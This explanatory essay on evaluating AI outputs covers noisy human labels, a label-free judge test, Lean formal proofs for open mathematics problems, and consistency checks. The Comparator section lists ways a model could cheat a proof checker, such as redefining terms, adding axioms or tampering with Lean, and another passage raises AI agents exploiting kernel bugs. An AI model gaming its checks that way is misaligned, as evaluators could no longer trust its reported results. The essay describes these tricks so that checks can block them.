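The stronger judge with the rules looks perfect here, but it also marked most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly as failures. The simple check isn't a full replacement either, because it relies on the benchmark's record of whether each task called for a change, which a company serving real customers doesn't have. With only 11 cases, the stronger judge's true miss rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths.

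Consistency is therefore a poor guide to a judge's quality. A tester who checked only whether the first judge repeated itself would have thought it excellent. A statistical correction works only if the judge rejects forbidden changes more often than permitted ones, which a judge that passes nearly every change can hardly do. Giving the judge better evidence is more promising. *Agent-as-a-Judge* focuses on judges that reach a verdict through explicit checks instead of only reading what the tester supplies. In the airline case, checking the database would reveal the cancellation.

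### When the human labels are wrong

Every method so far treats the human label as correct, so labellers' mistakes count against the judge, just as errors in an answer key count against a model.

The correction can even make a correct estimate wrong. Suppose 70% of a system's outputs are right, and a perfect judge passes exactly those. Human labellers pass 95% of the right outputs, but also 30% of the wrong ones because they read well. They therefore pass 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 75.5% of all outputs. This is 5.5 points more than the judge passes, so prediction-powered inference raises the estimate from the correct 70% to 75.5%. More labels from the same people would make the tester more confident of the wrong figure. Measured against these labels, the perfect judge would seem to have a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%.

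The problem gets worse as judges improve, because more of their disagreements with experts are the experts' mistakes. If experts are right 95% of the time, most disagreements are the judge's fault when it is right 70% of the time, but the experts' fault when it is right 97% of the time. Amazon Science also concludes from DeepFact that a disagreement may mean the benchmark is wrong. But the tester can't assume this without checking, because different models also make some of the same mistakes.

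New findings are especially hard to score. OpenAI acknowledges that if its code reviewer raises a new issue when given more time, a test on known bugs can't show whether the issue is real without more human input. A better reviewer could find more real bugs without scoring higher on the test.

Label errors do more damage when a system learns from them. Wahi's contract and compliance labels came from professional reviewers, but the software that loaded them reversed some of the reviewers' decisions. The optimizing model deleted correct compliance rules from its instructions to match one of the reversed labels.

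*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which combines human and model checks, lists noise in human labels among the things it doesn't fully model. Testers can reduce this noise by having several people label the sample, or by having experts re-examine every disagreement, as in DeepFact. Since the sample is small, they can spend much longer on each label than if people had to grade everything. If a judge halves the number of labels a test needs, it may be wiser to spend twice as long on each remaining label than to finish sooner.

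### Testing a judge without reference answers

de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes a way to test a judge that needs no labels at all. The idea comes from cryptographic protocols in which one party convinces another that it knows a secret without revealing it. Here the judge has to convince a verifier, which doesn't know the right labels, that it does.

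The method requires a rubric, meaning a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a rule that turns the answers into a label. For customer emails, the criteria might be whether the writer reports a fault and whether the writer asks for money back, and an email might count as a refund claim only if both answers are yes. For each email, the test runs as follows:

1. The judge produces a second email that it considers similar, with a label that should also fit the first. It can't change either afterwards.
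2. The verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One checks the parts: for each relevant passage in the first email, the second must have a passage that meets the same criteria. The other checks the whole: both emails must give the same list of answers to the criteria.
3. If the judge fails the challenge, the test for that email ends. Otherwise it starts another round with a new similar email.

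A judge that doesn't know the right label can prepare for either challenge but not both. De Wynter calculates that it has a 1/4 chance of passing a round, and so a (1/4)ᵏ chance of passing k rounds, which is 1.6% for three rounds. The share of items on which the judge succeeds then shows how far to trust it.

The algorithm also reverses some of the labels on which the judge failed, each with a probability φ that the tester chooses. If the judge's accuracy is α, the expected accuracy afterwards is at most

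1 − (1 − α)(1 − φ + φ(1/4)ᵏ).

For a judge that is right 80% of the time, with φ = 0.5 and three rounds, this comes to about 90%.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The rubric and the rule must completely determine the right label. If the tester isn't sure of them and uses a substitute, the guarantee covers only agreement with the substitute. The accuracy formula also assumes that there are two labels, that they are equally common, and that the judge bluffs on exactly the items it gets wrong. The last assumption fails if the judge sincerely misunderstands a criterion or guesses correctly. With only two labels, reversing a wrong one always gives the right one, but de Wynter also extends the method to more labels.

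In one experiment, de Wynter used strings of zeros and ones, for which a program can check every criterion. Even with these strings, the language model o3-mini did markedly worse when it had to write the similar item itself, so it chose one from a list instead. Another experiment applied the method to labelling text in West Frisian, a language with few labelled examples. A test without references would be most useful in cases like this, but someone or something still has to decide whether a West Frisian sentence meets a criterion. If a second language model does that, the tester has to trust that model. The method also helps little with contested medical answers, since HealthBench's physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of cases while applying the same written criteria.

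## Tests that need no answer key: machine-checked proofs and consistency checks

A tester doesn't need a reference answer if a program can check the output directly. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial formulas has an inverse. Alpöge said the counterexample came from Claude Fable 5. A computer algebra program can multiply the formulas out to confirm that they meet the conjecture's condition. It can then show that they give the same result at two different points, which rules out an inverse.

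*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) discusses two benchmarks, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, whose problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Neither check is fully reliable. HorizonMath accepts a formula for an unknown constant if it matches the constant to many digits, which is strong evidence but not proof. FrontierMath: Open Problems dropped two problems in July because their checking programs might not have recognised a correct solution. Its makers also estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable, because the object they ask for may not exist. Most open questions in mathematics can't be checked this way, because they ask for a proof that something holds in every case, and no single object can show that.

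### Proofs that a computer can check

FrontierMath Erdős therefore requires formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes so many steps that software generally checks them. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step. Proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

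Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

The benchmark has 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still listed there as unsolved. The oldest dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. A model gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

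A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more and showed that the answer to the 1931 question is no. The five models made 340 attempts in the main test. If each attempt had produced a prose proof, refereeing them all at First Proof's rate of 12 hours per proof would have taken about 4,100 hours.

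A model might also try to cheat, since it can submit any Lean code it likes. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, to compare each submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture. It blocks several kinds of cheating:

- **Proving something else.** The theorem in the submission must be identical to the trusted one.
- **Changing a definition.** A submission could redefine "prime" so that every number is prime, which would make many conjectures trivial. Every definition the conjecture depends on must also match the trusted copy.
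- **Assuming the result.** Lean lets authors add their own axioms, or write "sorry" where a proof is missing. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms.
- **Tampering with the software.** Comparator reruns the whole proof through the kernel in a separate environment, so it makes no difference what the model did to its own copy of Lean.

False acceptances should therefore be very rare if the kernel, Comparator and isolated environment work properly. False rejections are a bigger problem, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem. The prose proof was 18 pages, but the formal version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the library lacked. The 3% score may therefore substantially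 understate what GPT-6 Astra can prove.

### Checking the statement

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone formalises the theorem as follows: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

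aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This formal statement is false, although it looks right. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, whereas Fermat's theorem requires a, b and c to be positive. A model asked to prove or disprove the statement could correctly disprove it in a line or two.

A formal statement that mistranslates the original problem can also be true and easy to prove. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose the formal version says that there are primes p and q above any given number that differ by at most 2, but doesn't require them to be different. Then p and q can be the same prime, and the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the twin prime conjecture would still be open.

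Sometimes the original problem is unclear, and a proof checker can't be used to determine which reading its author meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, while the problem is still open under a third.

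Contributors to Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind library, had already written 50 of the benchmark's 68 formal statements. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. Epoch AI said at launch that its team members were not Lean experts, that errors might remain and that it was seeking further review.

Even a few wrong statements could do a lot of damage. Suppose 5% of the statements have a mistake that makes them easy to settle, and a model can settle 3% of the sound ones. The share of its successes that come from faulty statements is then

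0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 64%.

Humanity's Last Exam ended up with wrong answer keys in a similar way, but its faulty questions lowered scores, while loopholes that make a statement easier would raise them. Four capable models failed on all 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős, which suggests that it has no such loopholes. It could still contain mistakes that leave a problem just as hard.

How much people have to read depends on how much of the statement Mathlib already defines. The table's figures come from Xena and, for the zeta function result, from Leech and colleagues.

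| Result or conjecture | Formal statement beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None |
| A weaker result about the same zeta function | 9 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines |

The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. In November, Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that they were correct was that the proof worked. This argument is reasonable here because a definition that described the wrong group would leave the right one off the list, and the theorem would then probably be false and impossible to prove. The argument fails for the twin prime example, where the mistake makes the proof possible.

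### OpenAI's 372 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. At the time, 42% of the problems, or about 156, had a complete formal proof, and OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more as they became available. It warned in its release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

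Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a formal proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, according to Leech and colleagues, who consider this normal for frontier mathematics. The 17 known cases are 2.4% of the papers, a minimum that counts only errors found in the first four days.

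The withdrawals also show how errors spread when results depend on each other. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results in the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three papers independently had a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 91%.

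Formal proofs only help if they cover the result in question. Xena counted 290 theorems in the release with some Lean code, and for about 38 (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered more than that. As of 12 November, many of the papers had not been systematically checked to see whether the formal statements matched the papers and the proofs were valid. Xena's author had no reason to expect failures and said anyone could do the checks.

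### Seventeen million lines in a day

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked much faster. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released an AI-written proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every ten seconds would take about 47,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

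The certification rests on four checks. The first, checking the formal statement, was the easiest because people had already written the statement for Mathlib and experts in number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that work, which took place before any proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit this proof. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

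*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records some of these checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with an AI agent, Claude Code, but this matters little because the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run, and many others got the same results.

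Using several independent checkers reduces the risk from kernel bugs, since the checkers are unlikely to share one. Such bugs had been rare for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026 (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner hasn't seen one do this unless asked.

Breitner went further and wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Another program has to check that proof, so we still have to trust some software. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to get past all these programs, which is far less likely than a referee missing a mistake in a long paper.

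None of this explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the proof. That will take much longer than a day.

### Checking answers against each other

Consistency checks don't require a formal language, so they work on many more kinds of output. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 1998 as a partial answer to the oracle problem. The tester runs a system f on an input x and a changed input T(x), then checks a relation between f(x) and f(T(x)) that must hold if both outputs are right. For example, the sine of an angle x equals the sine of 180° − x. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° can run a program on 37° and 143°, and if the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong.

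A chess engine can be tested in the same way by mirroring a position. Suppose White is to move, and the engine gives the player to move a 70% chance of winning. The tester flips the board from top to bottom and swaps the colours, so that a white pawn on e4 becomes a black pawn on e5 and it is Black's turn. Nothing about the game has changed except the names of the players, so the engine should again say 70%. If it says 50% instead, and the true value of both positions is v, then

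|0.70 − v| + |0.50 − v| ≥ 0.20,

and at least one of the two evaluations is off by ten points or more. The tester has proved this without knowing v, or which evaluation is worse. A program can repeat the test on millions of positions.

If the engine gives 70% for both positions, it may still be wrong about both. Suppose each evaluation is the true value plus a bias b shared by both positions, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The bias cancels when the tester subtracts one evaluation from the other, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2·σ. If the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, σ is about 2.8 points, but b could be zero or 30 points. Consistency checks can therefore measure how erratic a system is, but not whether it makes the same mistake every time. The model judge that graded customer-service conversations, for example, was very consistent but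 often disagreed with the benchmark's scoring.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this approach for systems so strong that people can't judge their answers. They found that a chess engine far better than any human player sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. They also tested models on tasks that lacked ground truth for other reasons. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible because a record stands until someone beats it. An AI judge denied a defendant bail, but granted it after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record.

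Those models are old, and their failures are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, especially for forecasts, where the right answer isn't known until later. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

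That correlation makes consistency a useful early sign of quality, but it may weaken if developers start training models to be consistent. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is useless as a forecaster, even though its probabilities that each event will and won't happen always add up to 100%, as consistency requires.

People also have to check that the relation is correct. Unlike flipping a chess position from top to bottom, mirroring it from left to right moves the king to a different file, which affects castling. If a player can still castle, the two positions may have different values, and the test would report an error where there is none.

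### Tasks that neither method can settle

Formal proofs can also cover software if someone writes down exactly what a program should do, but nobody has done this for much everyday programming. When an issue description leaves the right behaviour open, as with the patches that Wu and colleagues couldn't judge, a proof checker lacks the same information that a human reviewer lacks.

Advice is even harder to check with these methods. In the chest-pain case, doctors disagree and there is no theorem to prove. A tester can check that a chatbot's advice stays the same when only the patient's name changes. A difference would be a real fault, but a chatbot that tells every patient to ignore the pain would pass the check.

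Summaries allow slightly stronger checks. If a tester changes an important figure in a report, the figure in the summary should change too. This check can catch a model that makes up numbers or relies on memory instead of the text, but it can't show whether the summary left out what the reader most needed to know, because that depends on the reader.

In matters of taste, a tester can check little more than whether a model's preferences are consistent. For example, a model that prefers poem A to poem B, and B to C, should also prefer A to C. A model can pass this test with poor judgment, for instance by ranking poems by length.
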